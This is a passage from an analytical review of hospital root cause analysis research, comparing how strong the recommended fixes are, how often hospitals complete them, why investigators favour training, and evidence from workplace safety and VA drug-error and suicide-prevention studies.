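| Kwok and colleagues | Hong Kong, 2016–2018 | 214 | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* | One US hospital, 2020–2021 | 67 | 148 | 10% | 24% | 57% |
| Peerally and colleagues | English national body, 2021–2022 | 22 | 39 | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | Three Australian states, 2022–2023 | 300 | 1,006 | 6% | 51% | 43% |

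The pooled review by Lea and colleagues is missing from the table because it includes the Hong Kong, Victorian and New York studies and so isn't independent of them. Of the 3,262 recommendations in the review that fit the hierarchy, 6.8% were strong, 28.2% intermediate and 65% weak.

Changing the investigation method may not shift these proportions either. England's National Health Service has been replacing RCA with a systems-based approach, and *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind from one mental health trust. The new reports scored better on involving patients and families and contained more than twice as many solutions, about 135 against 57. But administrative controls made up 89% of the solutions in the new reports and 82% in the old ones, a difference that means little with only seven reports in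 each group. These figures use the industrial hierarchy of controls, so they can't be compared directly with the VA percentages, but they are close to the share that Liberati and colleagues found in four British hospitals, 35 out of 42.

### How much depends on the coding

The strong tier is small in every study, but the split between intermediate and weak depends heavily on a few coding decisions, the biggest being how to classify policy reviews. The VA's list puts a new policy in the weaker tier but doesn't mention reviewing an existing one. Both Australian studies and the Hong Kong study count a review as intermediate. In Bowditch and colleagues' 2025 sample, policy reviews were the most common type of recommendation, with 250 codes, and counting them as weak would raise the weak share from 43% to 62%. The same change in Hong Kong would move only 39 recommendations and raise the weak share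 from 82% to 87.5%. A good part of the apparent gap between Australia and Hong Kong therefore comes from Australian teams proposing to revise a policy where Hong Kong teams proposed to train someone.

Lea and colleagues could not place 1,317 of their 4,579 recommendations (28.8%) in the hierarchy. About half of these were too vague, such as an instruction to "provide counseling", and 500 were changes to a process or routine. Simplifying a process counts as strong on the VA's list, so some of the 500 might deserve that rating. Even treating all of them as strong, which is surely too generous, would raise the strong share only from 6.8% to about 19%.

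The share of strong actions also depends on what a study counts. Only 6% of the codes in the 2025 Australian sample were strong, but 20% of the investigations had at least one strong recommendation. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* rates each report by its strongest action, which usually gives a higher share of strong results than counting every recommendation.

The National Patient Safety Foundation asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action per review, so rating whole investigations is closer to its rule than rating individual recommendations. In the Australian sample of 300 investigations, 42 made no recommendations and another 30 made only weak ones. The remaining 228 or so (76%) would satisfy the rule, some of them only because a policy review counts as intermediate.

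Counting every recommendation can also make a sensible plan look poor. Suppose a hospital buys pumps with a dose lock, trains the day staff and the night staff to use them, and writes a procedure for reporting faults. Three of its four actions are weak, but they support the lock, which provides most of the protection. In the totals, a plan of three memos would look only slightly worse. Few of the investigations in these studies can have produced a plan like the hospital's, though, given how many included no strong action.

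Researchers labelled fixes "weak" based on the hierarchy, not on anything they observed. The counts therefore show that hospitals chose badly only if the hierarchy's ranking is right. None of the studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed reported fully on whether incidents happened again.

The counts also don't show whether a team had a better option. Some hazards may have no practical engineering fix, but investigators did have an alternative in at least one group of Hong Kong cases. Doctors had prescribed drugs to patients with known allergies, and the software gave no warning because someone had typed the allergy into a free-text box that it couldn't check. Some reports recommended training or reminders to check allergy histories, while others recommended converting the free-text entries into a form the software could read, even though the incidents had the same cause. Kwok and colleagues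 attribute the inconsistency to investigating each incident separately.

### Which fixes hospitals complete

Investigation reports are usually written before anyone acts on their recommendations. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, could not tell from a Swedish university hospital's reports which recommendations the hospital had carried out, so they interviewed the managers who had commissioned the investigations, or their successors, about 254 recommendations from 2008 to 2010.

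The managers had acted on 113 of the recommendations (45%) and had not acted on 85 (33%). They didn't know whether the other 56 (22%) had been acted on. The hospital had no proper system for recording what it had done, and many of the managers were new. The clinical head of department had changed in 41 investigations, and the new head had looked at the recommendations in only six of these before the study began.

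Wrigstad and colleagues recorded how far up the organization each recommendation reached, rather than how strong it was. This is a rough guide to how many people had to cooperate. Managers had acted on 82 of the 175 recommendations that a department could carry out alone (47%), 30 of the 72 that needed another part of the hospital (42%), and one of the seven that needed an outside body. Inside the hospital, then, reach made only a modest difference. The researchers emphasize that 73% of the completed recommendations were departmental, but so were 69% of all recommendations.

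The interviews also showed that in 19 of 50 cases, the incident had led managers to make changes that the investigators never recommended. In one case, senior colleagues thought the official analysis was completely wrong and drew their own conclusions. Studies that count recommendations leave out these changes, which could be stronger or weaker than the recommended ones.

*Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* has the best evidence on how often corrective actions in each strength tier are completed. As cases came before the hospital's multidisciplinary safety review meeting in 2020 and 2021, the researchers recorded the corrective actions and the contributing factors, which they grouped into 15 themes. Of the 67 events, 57 led to more than one action. The researchers followed the actions through 2023 and rated their strength afterward. The published completion rates correspond to the approximate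 numbers below.

| Tier | Actions | Completion rate | Completed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 84 | 97.6% | 82 | 2 |
| Intermediate | 36 | 80.6% | 29 | 7 |
| Strong | 15 | 73.3% | 11 | 4 |

The hospital was less likely to complete stronger actions, and *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* reports that the differences between tiers were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The evidence is clearest for the difference between weak actions and the rest. The hospital completed 82 of 84 weak actions, compared with 40 of 51 in the other two tiers combined. There were only 15 strong actions, so the 95% confidence interval for their completion rate runs from about 48% to 89%, which includes the intermediate rate, and completing one more would have raised the strong rate to 80%.

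Overall, the American hospital completed about 122 of its 135 rated actions, or 90%, twice the Swedish share. The hospital tracked its actions as it went, while the Swedish researchers relied on what managers could remember or look up years later, so the gap could reflect better record-keeping as much as better follow-through.

A hospital completes a training action by holding the session, so the 97.6% completion rate for weak actions doesn't mean that 97.6% of them were still having an effect in 2023.

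At this hospital, at least, strong fixes were scarce mainly because teams seldom proposed them. The share of strong actions fell only slightly between proposal and completion, from 11% of the rated actions the hospital planned to 9% of those it completed. Completing all 15 planned strong actions would have added four. If the teams had proposed 30 and the hospital had completed the same 73%, it would have added 11.

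## Why investigators choose weak fixes

Investigators sometimes find a cause that a design change could remove and still recommend training. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a cataract patient received the wrong lens. The surgeon had brought the right lens into the operating room, and an assistant had brought the wrong one. The investigators named the second lens as a cause, along with a failed double check. Their plan included a protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility, a training program, better documentation and a poster about double checks. None of these limited the number of lenses in the room. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital picked and implanted a wrong lens.

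*What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), by Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel, examines the gap between the causes investigators find and the fixes they propose. They interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators: six from health care, four from road traffic, and three each from rail, shipping, nuclear power and the workplace safety authority. Many ended their analysis at "preventable causes", the level at which they could find a remedy that was practical at the time.

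In a summary that shares the study's title, Ben Hutchinson reports that the investigators believed they fixed what they found, although their accounts suggested otherwise. Some stopped investigating after tracing three steps back from the event, others once they had about five fixes. They also described shortages of time and money, witnesses they couldn't reach, and managers who disliked criticism. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel point out that most of these obstacles resemble the organizational conditions that contribute to accidents, rather than errors in reasoning.

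The study's 22 interviews can show that these pressures exist in several industries, but not how much each one matters. Other research helps separate their effects.

### Stopping at staff behavior

Kwok and colleagues classed 233 (46%) of the 504 root causes in Hong Kong's reports as staff behavior. The usual response to these causes was to discuss the incident at a department meeting, re-educate the person involved or hold a one-off training session.

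The largest group of causes, 152 of the 504, were labeled "violations" of a policy or guideline. In safety research, a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, but many panels applied the word to people who had forgotten a check or had not been aware of the situation, and did not investigate why. This mislabeling is unfair to the staff. It also steers teams toward discipline or a reminder, when recognizing that someone forgot a check might have led them to a better fix, such as redesigning the task.

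But stopping at behavior can't explain all of Hong Kong's weak recommendations. Suppose the recommendations were spread evenly across the causes, and every one that addressed staff behavior was weak. About two-thirds of the rest would still have to be weak to reach the overall 82%. This is partly because the researchers counted 87 gaps in education and training as "system" causes, and training is a natural response to those. But panels also chose training for other system problems. After a patient received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, one panel blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. It didn't say what had been unclear, and recommended sharing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

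Of the 1,458 codes that Bowditch and colleagues assigned to contributing factors in the Australian sample, 47% concerned people and only 2% concerned the immediate physical surroundings, such as bed layout. In 32 of the 300 investigations, people were the only factor. The researchers think this focus led to the weaker recommendations, but they did not check whether the reports that blamed people also had the weakest fixes.

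Investigators may focus on people because interviews and documents, often their only sources, readily show who did what. An investigator may have to watch the work or simulate it to learn that a screen is confusing or that everyone skips a step on busy days.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) shows how investigating further can reveal more to fix. In an example from radiation oncology, an unsafe act by frontline staff results partly from a flawed procedure. Department managers wrote the procedure without knowing about similar unsafe acts, because staff had not reported them. A team that stopped at the unsafe act would probably retrain the staff, whereas one that continued could also correct the procedure and the reporting system.

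Cedergren and Petersen (2011) argue in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* that the choice of where to stop looking for causes is arbitrary, so investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen heavily influence which causes they emphasize.

### Authority and money

Most hospital teams cannot buy equipment, rebuild a ward or change software themselves. In Hong Kong, all public hospitals share one electronic patient record system. If a panel finds a flaw in it, the proposed correction has to go through consultations, several hospital and central committees, and feasibility tests, which usually take months if not years, according to Kwok and colleagues. Meanwhile, colleagues may decide that the panel misunderstood the incident, or resent a major change that they blame on one person's mistake.

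Under these conditions, a panel has good reason to recommend something its own department can do. Kwok and colleagues suggest that panels also choose weaker actions to avoid responsibility for the consultation process. The three researchers worked for the authority that runs the hospitals, so they knew the procedures well, but they reviewed reports and did not interview the panels. Their explanation of the panels' motives is therefore an informed guess, supported partly by earlier research elsewhere.

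*The problem with root cause analysis* describes how similar pressures shape the report. Investigators usually work for the organization they are investigating. They have to finish on time, keep working with the people they interview, and deal with senior colleagues who may have an interest in the result. The team may settle on a cause that is convenient for everyone and edit out causes and solutions that seem beyond the organization's remit or capacity, so the finished report may differ from what the team discussed. Some causes are outside a hospital's control, such as a supplier's badly designed device, but hospitals tend to take responsibility for those too, even though they can't correct them.

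This account draws on earlier studies rather than new data. If it is right, researchers who read only the final reports will underestimate how often teams recognized a deeper cause, because the reports don't include that evidence.

Investigators outside health care describe the same problem. For the follow-up report *Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then what?"), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed the interviews, added three with air traffic investigators, and held nine focus groups. They found four main kinds of resistance to recommendations: cost, unwillingness to follow rules, demands for stronger justification, and a belief that safety isn't very important. They also found that the choice of fix depended only partly on which causes the analysis had ranked as most important. It also depended on how easily investigators could think of a concrete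 measure.

A broader mandate seems to help investigators avoid weak fixes. *Learning from accident investigations*, which compared accident investigation boards in three countries, concluded from interviews that boards with broader mandates had more potential to examine accidents from several angles. This evidence is indirect, because a broader analysis does not guarantee a stronger fix.

Investigators may also overestimate the obstacles. At the Swedish university hospital described in the previous section, managers acted on recommendations that needed help from another part of the hospital almost as often as on those a department could carry out alone. But investigators may have proposed only the cross-department changes they expected to succeed.

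### Short deadlines

Hong Kong's panels must submit their reports within eight weeks. *The problem with root cause analysis* gives limits of 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US. One leader whom Brunton and Lawn interviewed for *Investigating the investigations* (2026) had only 28 days.

Brunton and Lawn interviewed 15 senior leaders in Australian public health care who commission or oversee investigations. One said, "We're racing deadlines rather than learning properly from the event." Another had spent two weeks assembling a team, which would use up half of a 28-day limit. Investigators generally did the work on top of their normal jobs. The interviews lasted only about half an hour each, and the leaders came from a small fraction of the country's public health networks, so their complaints may not be typical.

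Other studies also found that time is short. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 108 Swedish investigators, who considered staffing for investigations rather scarce. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a 2025 study of staff in Australia and other countries, health workers said that clinicians' workloads limited the quality of recommendations.

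When time is short, the recommendations probably suffer more than the analysis, because teams write them last. Wrigstad and colleagues cite earlier research showing that investigators spend little time on recommendations compared with other parts of the process. A team with one afternoon left can write "retrain staff" in a minute, but would need to talk to engineers, suppliers and the finance department before it could responsibly propose a new pump. Still, no one in this literature has compared similar teams with longer and shorter deadlines, so a few more weeks might only lead teams to recommend more training.

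### Missing expertise

Human factors is the study of how people interact with equipment, tasks and surroundings. A human factors specialist might notice that two buttons are too close together, while a doctor would notice only that a colleague pressed the wrong one.

Few hospital teams have this training. When Kwok and colleagues wrote their review, Hong Kong's hospital authority had not run central RCA training since 2009. The clinical experts on its panels were usually doctors with more than ten years' experience, who had qualified before local medical schools taught much about safety systems. At one English hospital trust, interviewees for *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?* reported that investigators had no formal training and that senior doctors had no training in human factors. Lea and colleagues reviewed 11 studies, of which two mentioned specific training for investigators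 and none described a method for generating recommendations.

Bowditch and colleagues compare their results with research on aviation incidents, where human factors experts often identified 15 or 16 contributing factors per investigation. The Australian hospital teams averaged about three. Expertise may explain much of the difference, but aviation incidents and records also differ from those in hospitals. Finding more causes doesn't necessarily lead to a good fix.

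According to Hutchinson, none of the 22 Swedish investigators mentioned poor methods as a constraint. This is weak evidence against poor methods as an explanation for weak fixes, since people who have never learned a technique are unlikely to notice that they lack it.

### Rewards for finishing

If managers are judged on how many actions they close, they have a reason to prefer actions that are easy to close. The American hospital in the previous section completed nearly all of its weak actions and about three-quarters of its strong ones, so a manager would have a better chance of closing a weak action, such as training.

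There is little evidence that managers reason this way. The leaders whom Brunton and Lawn interviewed described performance targets for completing investigations on time, which are not quite the same as targets for closing actions. One said, "No one checks later whether the recommendations actually made a difference." Another valued investigations partly because they gave the organization "a level of protection because we've done something", which a memo may provide as well as a redesigned ward.

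Hong Kong's monitoring has a similar gap, because its head office meets hospital representatives every six months to review progress on recommendations but does not evaluate their results. *The problem with root cause analysis* adds that hospitals have few incentives to follow up on action plans, and that teams under pressure can come to treat the report as the end product. These conditions would reward weak fixes, but showing that they cause weak fixes would require comparing hospitals that track whether actions are completed with hospitals that track results.

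### When a weak fix is reasonable

Some weak fixes, including many interim ones, are good decisions. Hutchinson reports that some Swedish investigators used cheaper remedies while they waited for better ones. This approach works only if someone eventually implements the better remedy.

Investigators also choose weak fixes because they are unsure of the cause. A hospital that buys new pumps and then discovers that ambiguous prescriptions caused the errors has wasted a lot of money, whereas it can withdraw a memo at almost no cost. But the doubt has to be considerable to justify the weaker fix. In the earlier worked example, the pump lock prevented more errors than a single training session once it was working for about 26% of infusions. By the same arithmetic, if every pump has the lock and only the lock depends on the team being right about the cause, the lock still prevents more errors on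 average as long as the team is more than about 26% sure. Doubt about the cause is therefore a good argument for training mainly when the lock is expensive or hard to reverse.

For the same reason, "additional study" can be more sensible than its place in the weaker tier suggests. Kwok and colleagues expect some of the studies proposed in Hong Kong to lead to stronger actions once someone has shown that those actions are feasible.

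A hazard can also be too rare to justify an expensive fix. *The problem with root cause analysis* warns that investigating incidents one at a time can commit resources to preventing specific, very rare events. If an accident happens once every 40 years at a hospital, and a new device lasts 20 years, even a perfect device would prevent only half an accident on average before it wore out, so the money might do more good elsewhere.

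But a hazard looks less rare when more hospitals are counted. Across 43 hospitals like that one, the same accident would happen about once a year, and a change to a shared purchasing contract or computer system could be well worth the cost. This is one reason Kwok, Peerally, Bowditch and their colleagues all recommend analyzing similar incidents together.

Strong fixes can also create new hazards. Putting a drug in a locked cabinet may prevent mix-ups but delay treatment in an emergency. Some of the Swedish investigators recognized that their own proposals could add complexity without reducing risk. Sometimes a team looks for a strong fix and can't find one. A hospital system in Virginia investigated a case in which a new employee failed to recognize that a patient was deteriorating. The team proposed education, mentoring and a better orientation program, and rated these as intermediate at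 best, even with simulation.

These arguments justify many individual choices, but they don't fit the Hong Kong allergy cases well. The cause there was clear, the same kind of incident kept happening, and some panels had already proposed a better fix.

### Adding human factors in Virginia

*Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action* (Wolf, Gorman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Carilion Clinic, a seven-hospital system in Virginia, adapted the National Patient Safety Foundation's guideline to get stronger fixes from its investigations. Fifteen staff spent three days redefining who does what after a serious event. The clinic then wrote its own guidebook, trained all its patient safety staff on practice cases, and brought in senior leaders early to remove obstacles. Human factors engineers worked with the investigation teams throughout. If human error had contributed to an event, the team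 had to investigate further and develop a fix stronger than education or a policy change.

Four raters, three of them human factors experts, scored the actions from 44 investigations before the change and 13 after it, without knowing which period each action came from. They then met to agree on final scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2016 to September 2018 | September 2018 to February 2020 |
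| Events investigated | 44 | 13 |
| Actions | 230 | 79 |
| Events with at least one strong action | 19 (43%) | 9 (69%) |
| Events with two or more strong actions | 3 (7%) | 7 (54%) |

The rise from 43% to 69% could easily be chance. Wolf and colleagues report a p-value of 0.123 from Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. If the new process had made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight. The increase in events with two or more strong actions is much harder to attribute to chance, since the same test gives a p-value of about 0.0006.

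Even a real increase might not be due to human factors. The clinic changed its training, leadership involvement, software and division of labor at the same time, and had no comparison group of hospitals that kept the old process. It also changed how it selected events for investigation, so the later ones may have been easier to fix. The number of investigations fell from about 1.4 a month to 0.8, which could have left more time for each. And teams told to go beyond education and policy should produce more actions labeled strong, whether or not those actions are better.

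The labels are debatable. After one incident involving a ventilator, the raters classed as strong both mounting the ventilator permanently on the wall and placing gauss alarms, which warn of strong magnetic fields, on all portable equipment. The VA's list puts audible alarms in its weaker tier. Because the raters were blinded, generous scoring should have affected both periods about equally, but it makes the 69% figure hard to compare with those from other hospitals. Wolf and colleagues confirmed that the clinic had carried out its strong actions, but didn't check whether each one was still in place.

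### Prompting people for better options

A cheaper approach is to change how people brainstorm. Card, Simsekler and colleagues argue in *Use of the Generating Options for Active Risk Control (GO-ARC) Technique* that engineers learn to design solutions, whereas health workers learn to analyze a safety problem but get little help in solving it. Their technique gives people five prompts, each with a definition and examples. Three are in the hierarchy of controls: elimination, design controls (another name for engineering controls) and administrative controls. The other two are detection (finding out in time that something is going wrong) and preparedness (having a response and the resources for it ready).

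The researchers tested the prompts in an online experiment with risk managers and other health workers. A computer randomly assigned participants to two groups, and 65 gave usable answers. Everyone first brainstormed freely about a fatal drug overdose. For a second case, the suicide of a patient who had walked out of a psychiatric unit, 41 people brainstormed freely again and 24 used the prompts. Two researchers coded the answers.

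| Average per person | Free brainstorming, first case | Free brainstorming, second case | Prompts group, first case | Prompts group, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination options | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 1.04 |
| Design options | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Administrative options | 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.71 | 7.42 |
| Share that were not administrative | 18% | 12% | 10% | 29% |

The difference between the groups' changes was statistically significant (p < 0.01). People who used the prompts thought of about eight times as many design options as before, and twice as many administrative ones. This suggests that ordinary brainstorming misses ideas that health workers could have without more authority or a human factors degree.

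The quality of the ideas is less clear. Asking people for design controls will naturally produce more of them, and the coding didn't measure whether they were practical. One participant's proposal to "eliminate psychiatric services from the facility" counted as elimination, the top category. Another participant suggested a holding area with two sets of locked doors, which a hospital could build. The direct comparison also covered only one case, and participants worked alone, with no deadline, budget or senior colleague to consider.

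Card and colleagues acknowledge that better options do not guarantee better decisions. They cite an earlier case study of a hospital that used the prompts as part of a larger toolkit for choosing and managing fixes. Its staff came up with 12 ways to reduce pressure ulcers and put all seven of the non-administrative ones in the action plan.

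## Whether stronger fixes prevent more harm

Helping investigators recommend stronger fixes is worthwhile only if those fixes prevent more harm than weaker ones. The broadest evidence comes from workplace safety. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a Campbell systematic review, covers 100 studies of 120 attempts to prevent accidents, found in a search that ended in July 2015. It concludes that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, especially when workers don't have to decide to use them.

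### Accidents at work

Dyreborg and colleagues sorted the studies by what each fix is meant to change, rather than by the hierarchy of controls, because the hierarchy has no obvious place for laws or workplace culture. Fixes aimed at individuals can target attitudes (through campaigns and classes), behavior (through skills training and coaching) or physical fitness. Fixes aimed at the organization can target the "safety climate", meaning the priority that people at a workplace give to safety over goals such as output, or "structural" conditions, which include laws, inspections, financial incentives, administrative controls and engineering controls. A further category covers combinations. Training falls into two of these categories, because a lecture about hazards is meant to change attitudes and practicing a task is meant to change behavior.

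The table gives the main results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of injury with the fix by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. When injuries are uncommon, a ratio of 0.28 means roughly 72% fewer of them. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect.

| Fix | Evidence | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls, up to a year | Controlled before-and-after studies | 0.28 | 0.10–0.75 |
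| Engineering controls, up to a year | One randomized trial | 0.72 | 0.29–1.83 |
| Engineering controls that need no decision by the worker | Randomized and controlled studies | 0.31 | 0.24–0.42 |
| Skills training, up to a year | One controlled study | 0.91 | 0.39–2.12 |
| Skills training, two years | One controlled study | 0.60 | 0.43–0.83 |
| Teaching, up to a year | Three controlled studies | 0.90 | 0.56–1.46 |

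The figure of 0.28 is less reliable than it looks because it combines only two studies. (Pooling their published results by the usual method reproduces both the figure and its interval.) One tested a safer knife for opening boxes, and the other tested safer bins for used needles and other sharp instruments. The bin study found an odds ratio of 0.18 for injuries involving the bins but 0.85 for all sharps injuries, evidently because most of them happen elsewhere. A strong fix can nearly eliminate one hazard but only modestly reduce the total number of injuries, which is the coverage problem from the pump example.

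Most of these studies compare a fix with ordinary practice, so ranking one fix above another means comparing results from different workplaces. A few allow closer comparisons, such as the box-knife study, in which the safer knife had an odds ratio of 0.51 and training young workers to use a knife properly had one of 0.91. This order matches the hierarchy, although neither result is statistically significant.

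Two studies of loggers in West Virginia show a wider gap. Companies that began using feller-bunchers, machines that replace some of the most dangerous chainsaw work, had an odds ratio of 0.27 compared with the rest of the industry. A state initiative that gave company representatives eight hours of training, along with site visits and incentives, had a ratio of 1.00. The companies that bought the machines may also have been richer or better run, which could explain part of their result.

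In the fairest comparison, a randomized trial in hospital wards led by van der Molen, the estimated benefit was larger for training than for a safer device. One group received needles with a built-in safety device, and another received a one-hour interactive presentation about needle injuries. The odds ratio was 0.72 for the needles and 0.45 for the presentation. The intervals around both estimates are too wide to establish which was better, or whether either worked, but the trial doesn't support the idea that the device was the obvious choice.

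### Whether workers have to decide

Dyreborg and colleagues describe two hospital studies in which managers trained staff to use safer needle devices and then removed the old ones. Needle injuries fell by 80% in one and 51% in the other. At an 800-bed hospital in Texas, where staff could still get the old devices, injuries fell by 22%.

Equipment for lifting patients had similarly uneven results. One American study examined mobile lifts introduced alongside a policy against lifting by hand. Injuries from handling patients fell by 44% at a community hospital but did not change at a medical center. Staff rarely used the lifts, and the researchers suspected that part of the apparent fall came from a new policy that charged each unit for its injuries and so discouraged reporting. In three long-term care facilities that installed ceiling lifts, injuries also fell gradually, by 44% over four years.

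These contrasts support the review's conclusion about workers' decisions better than its pooled figures do. In studies that tracked injuries over time, the pooled odds ratio was 0.58 for controls that worked on their own and 0.55 for those that needed someone to use them, so the first kind had no larger effect. Dyreborg and colleagues read this as a sign that the first kind works better, because its interval is narrower and excludes 1, but a narrower interval only means that the effect is more certain.

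Laws provide a test on a national scale. After the United States required hospitals to use safer needle devices, needle injuries fell by about a third, and Dyreborg and colleagues consider this the clearest result among the laws they reviewed. A federal rule requiring training for surface miners had no convincing effect. Permanently disabling injuries declined after it took effect, but other injuries did not follow the same pattern, so the training probably did not cause the decline.

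### Weaker fixes that worked

Some fixes from the bottom of the hierarchy have prevented many injuries. A Norwegian metalworking employer made eye protection compulsory and fired workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. Protective equipment and rules are the two lowest levels of the industrial ranking. The rule might have achieved little without such strict enforcement, though, and few hospitals would dismiss a nurse for skipping a double check.

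A Swedish telephone company tried four ways of reducing its drivers' road accidents and compared each with a control group over about two years.

| Approach | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Group discussions | 0.53 | 0.36–0.77 |
| Driver training | 0.60 | 0.43–0.83 |
| Group bonus, reduced after each accident | 0.72 | 0.53–0.96 |
| Safety campaign | 1.39 | 0.96–2.01 |

The VA's list would probably put the training and the campaign together near the bottom, but the training clearly reduced accidents, while the campaign may have increased them. The training took nearly eight hours and included a skid simulator and supervised driving in traffic. The campaign used meetings, films and pamphlets. These results are good evidence for Liberati and colleagues' objection that "training" covers very different things. In the discussions, small groups of drivers met three times to talk about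 road safety, and the company agreed to act on their suggestions. Dyreborg and colleagues suspect that this promise contributed to the effect. If so, the discussions may have worked partly by producing other fixes.

Programs that targeted both individuals and organizations also did well, with a pooled odds ratio of 0.62 in the first year. Every controlled study in that group included at least one engineering control. In one of the other studies, American hospitals reduced slips, trips and falls among staff by 58% with a program that included new flooring, ice removal, slip-resistant shoes and awareness campaigns. It is unknown how much each part contributed. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that training is ineffective without other measures, but caution that it can be essential alongside them.

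The review includes only two evaluations of administrative controls on their own, too few to judge them, although new policies are among the most common recommendations after hospital accidents. Dyreborg and colleagues also found only limited evidence on whether engineering controls keep working beyond three years, and it mostly suggested a small effect. They rated only about a third of the studies as high quality and could not check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

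Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), which RAND Europe prepared for the safety charity, is even more cautious. It covers 53 reviews published since 2015, including the one by Dyreborg and colleagues, and says that no general conclusions are possible about what works across industries. Most of the reviews that assessed the quality of their studies rated it poor or moderate. Researchers seldom counted injuries. In one review of 90 evaluations of safety training, only three evaluations counted them. The others measured outcomes such as workers' knowledge, so a course could look successful even if nobody had checked whether it reduced injuries.

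The two documents conflict less than they seem to. Lloyd's Register Foundation assessed the quality of the evidence but did not pool any effects, so it offers no alternative estimate for engineering controls. Its assessment is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the advantage in the Campbell review, but much less reason to doubt the order.

### Drug errors in Veterans Affairs hospitals

In a 2008 VA study, *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events*, Mills, Neily and colleagues examined what VA hospitals did about medication errors and close calls. They collected 143 RCAs of single events from the 2004 fiscal year and 111 "aggregated" reviews, in which a hospital analyzes several months of similar events together. The aggregated reviews covered 4,834 events. The two sets of reports contained 993 actions in total.

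The researchers then interviewed 119 patient safety managers, or people they chose to answer for them. For each action, they asked whether the hospital had carried it out, whether anyone had measured its effect, and how things were now on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". Hospitals had fully implemented about 76% of the actions.

The main analysis used the 560 actions that addressed the root cause and that hospitals had fully implemented and measured. The researchers calculated correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

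| Type of action | Number among the 560 | Correlation with reported improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and education | 133 | −0.117 | 0.005 |
| Equipment or computers | 46 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| Changes to care at the bedside | 127 | 0.101 | 0.017 |

Alerts and forcing functions in drug ordering, a subgroup of the bedside changes, had a correlation of 0.097. All of these results are in the direction the VA's hierarchy predicts.

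The correlations are also very small. Squaring them shows that training accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in success and equipment for about 1%. Whether the hospital had carried out the action at all had a much stronger correlation with success, at 0.464 across the full set.

A small correlation can still reflect a noticeable difference, because only a minority of the actions involved training. If managers rated 30% of the 560 actions "much better", for example, a correlation of −0.117 would mean that about 20% of the training actions got that rating, compared with 33% of the others. This gap would matter to a hospital if the ratings were reliable.

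The ratings are the bigger problem because safety managers were judging their own hospitals' work. Those who had learned from the VA that training is a weak action might well remember training as less successful, and most hospitals had little data to correct that impression. Of the outcome measures in the action plans, 59.7% only checked whether the hospital had made the change, and 23.4% measured effects on patients. A manager could therefore rate an action "much better" without knowing whether fewer patients had received the wrong drug.

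Mills and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias in self-reports and describe their findings as associations rather than causes. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that equipment changes "are effective" and that training without action was associated with worse outcomes. The negative correlation between training and "much better" means only that managers chose this top rating less often for training, which doesn't show that training made anything worse.

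The researchers also tested many relationships, so they could expect a few p-values around 0.02 by chance. Their categories don't match the VA's tiers. In the single-event reports, 34 of the 143 "training" actions were reminders or cognitive aids, and the VA's hierarchy puts cognitive aids in the intermediate tier. The study gives no correlation for changes to policies and procedures, which made up a quarter of all actions.

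A systematic review by Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (2022), found ten later studies of what happened after VA hospitals acted on RCA recommendations. All ten reported improvement, but all were retrospective and they measured success in different ways.

A perfect record like this may be partly due to timing. Hospitals tend to act after an unusually bad period, and an ordinary period usually follows, whatever they do. Suppose 100 hospitals each average two serious drug errors a year, and any hospital that has five or more in a year introduces a fix. About five hospitals will reach that number in a given year by chance alone. The next year they will average two again, a fall of more than 60%, even if none of the fixes worked. This effect, called regression to the mean, exaggerates the benefit of weak fixes, such as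 memos, as much as that of strong ones, such as new pumps.

Individual VA reports are more mixed. AHRQ PSNet's *Root cause analysis of serious adverse events among older patients* (2016) describes a 2014 study of VA patients aged 65 and over. Nearly all the root cause analyses led hospitals to carry out an action plan, but only 40% of the plans were judged effective.

### Removing hazards from psychiatric wards

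The best evidence that a strong fix prevents harm in hospitals comes from a VA program to prevent suicides on psychiatric wards. In 2006, a VA committee drew up the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist, which staff use to inspect a ward for physical dangers. According to Mills and Watts, in *A Checklist to Identify Inpatient Suicide Hazards in Veterans Affairs Hospitals*, 113 facilities used it and found 7,642 hazards, most commonly anchor points for hanging. By the end of the first year, the facilities had dealt with 5,834 of them (76%).

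Despite its name, the program is mainly a stronger action, because the checklist is a tool for finding things to remove or replace.

*Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* counted suicides on VA psychiatric wards from 2000 to 2015, using RCA reports. The rate fell 82%, from 4.2 per 100,000 admissions before hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.74 afterward, with no sign that the effect faded.

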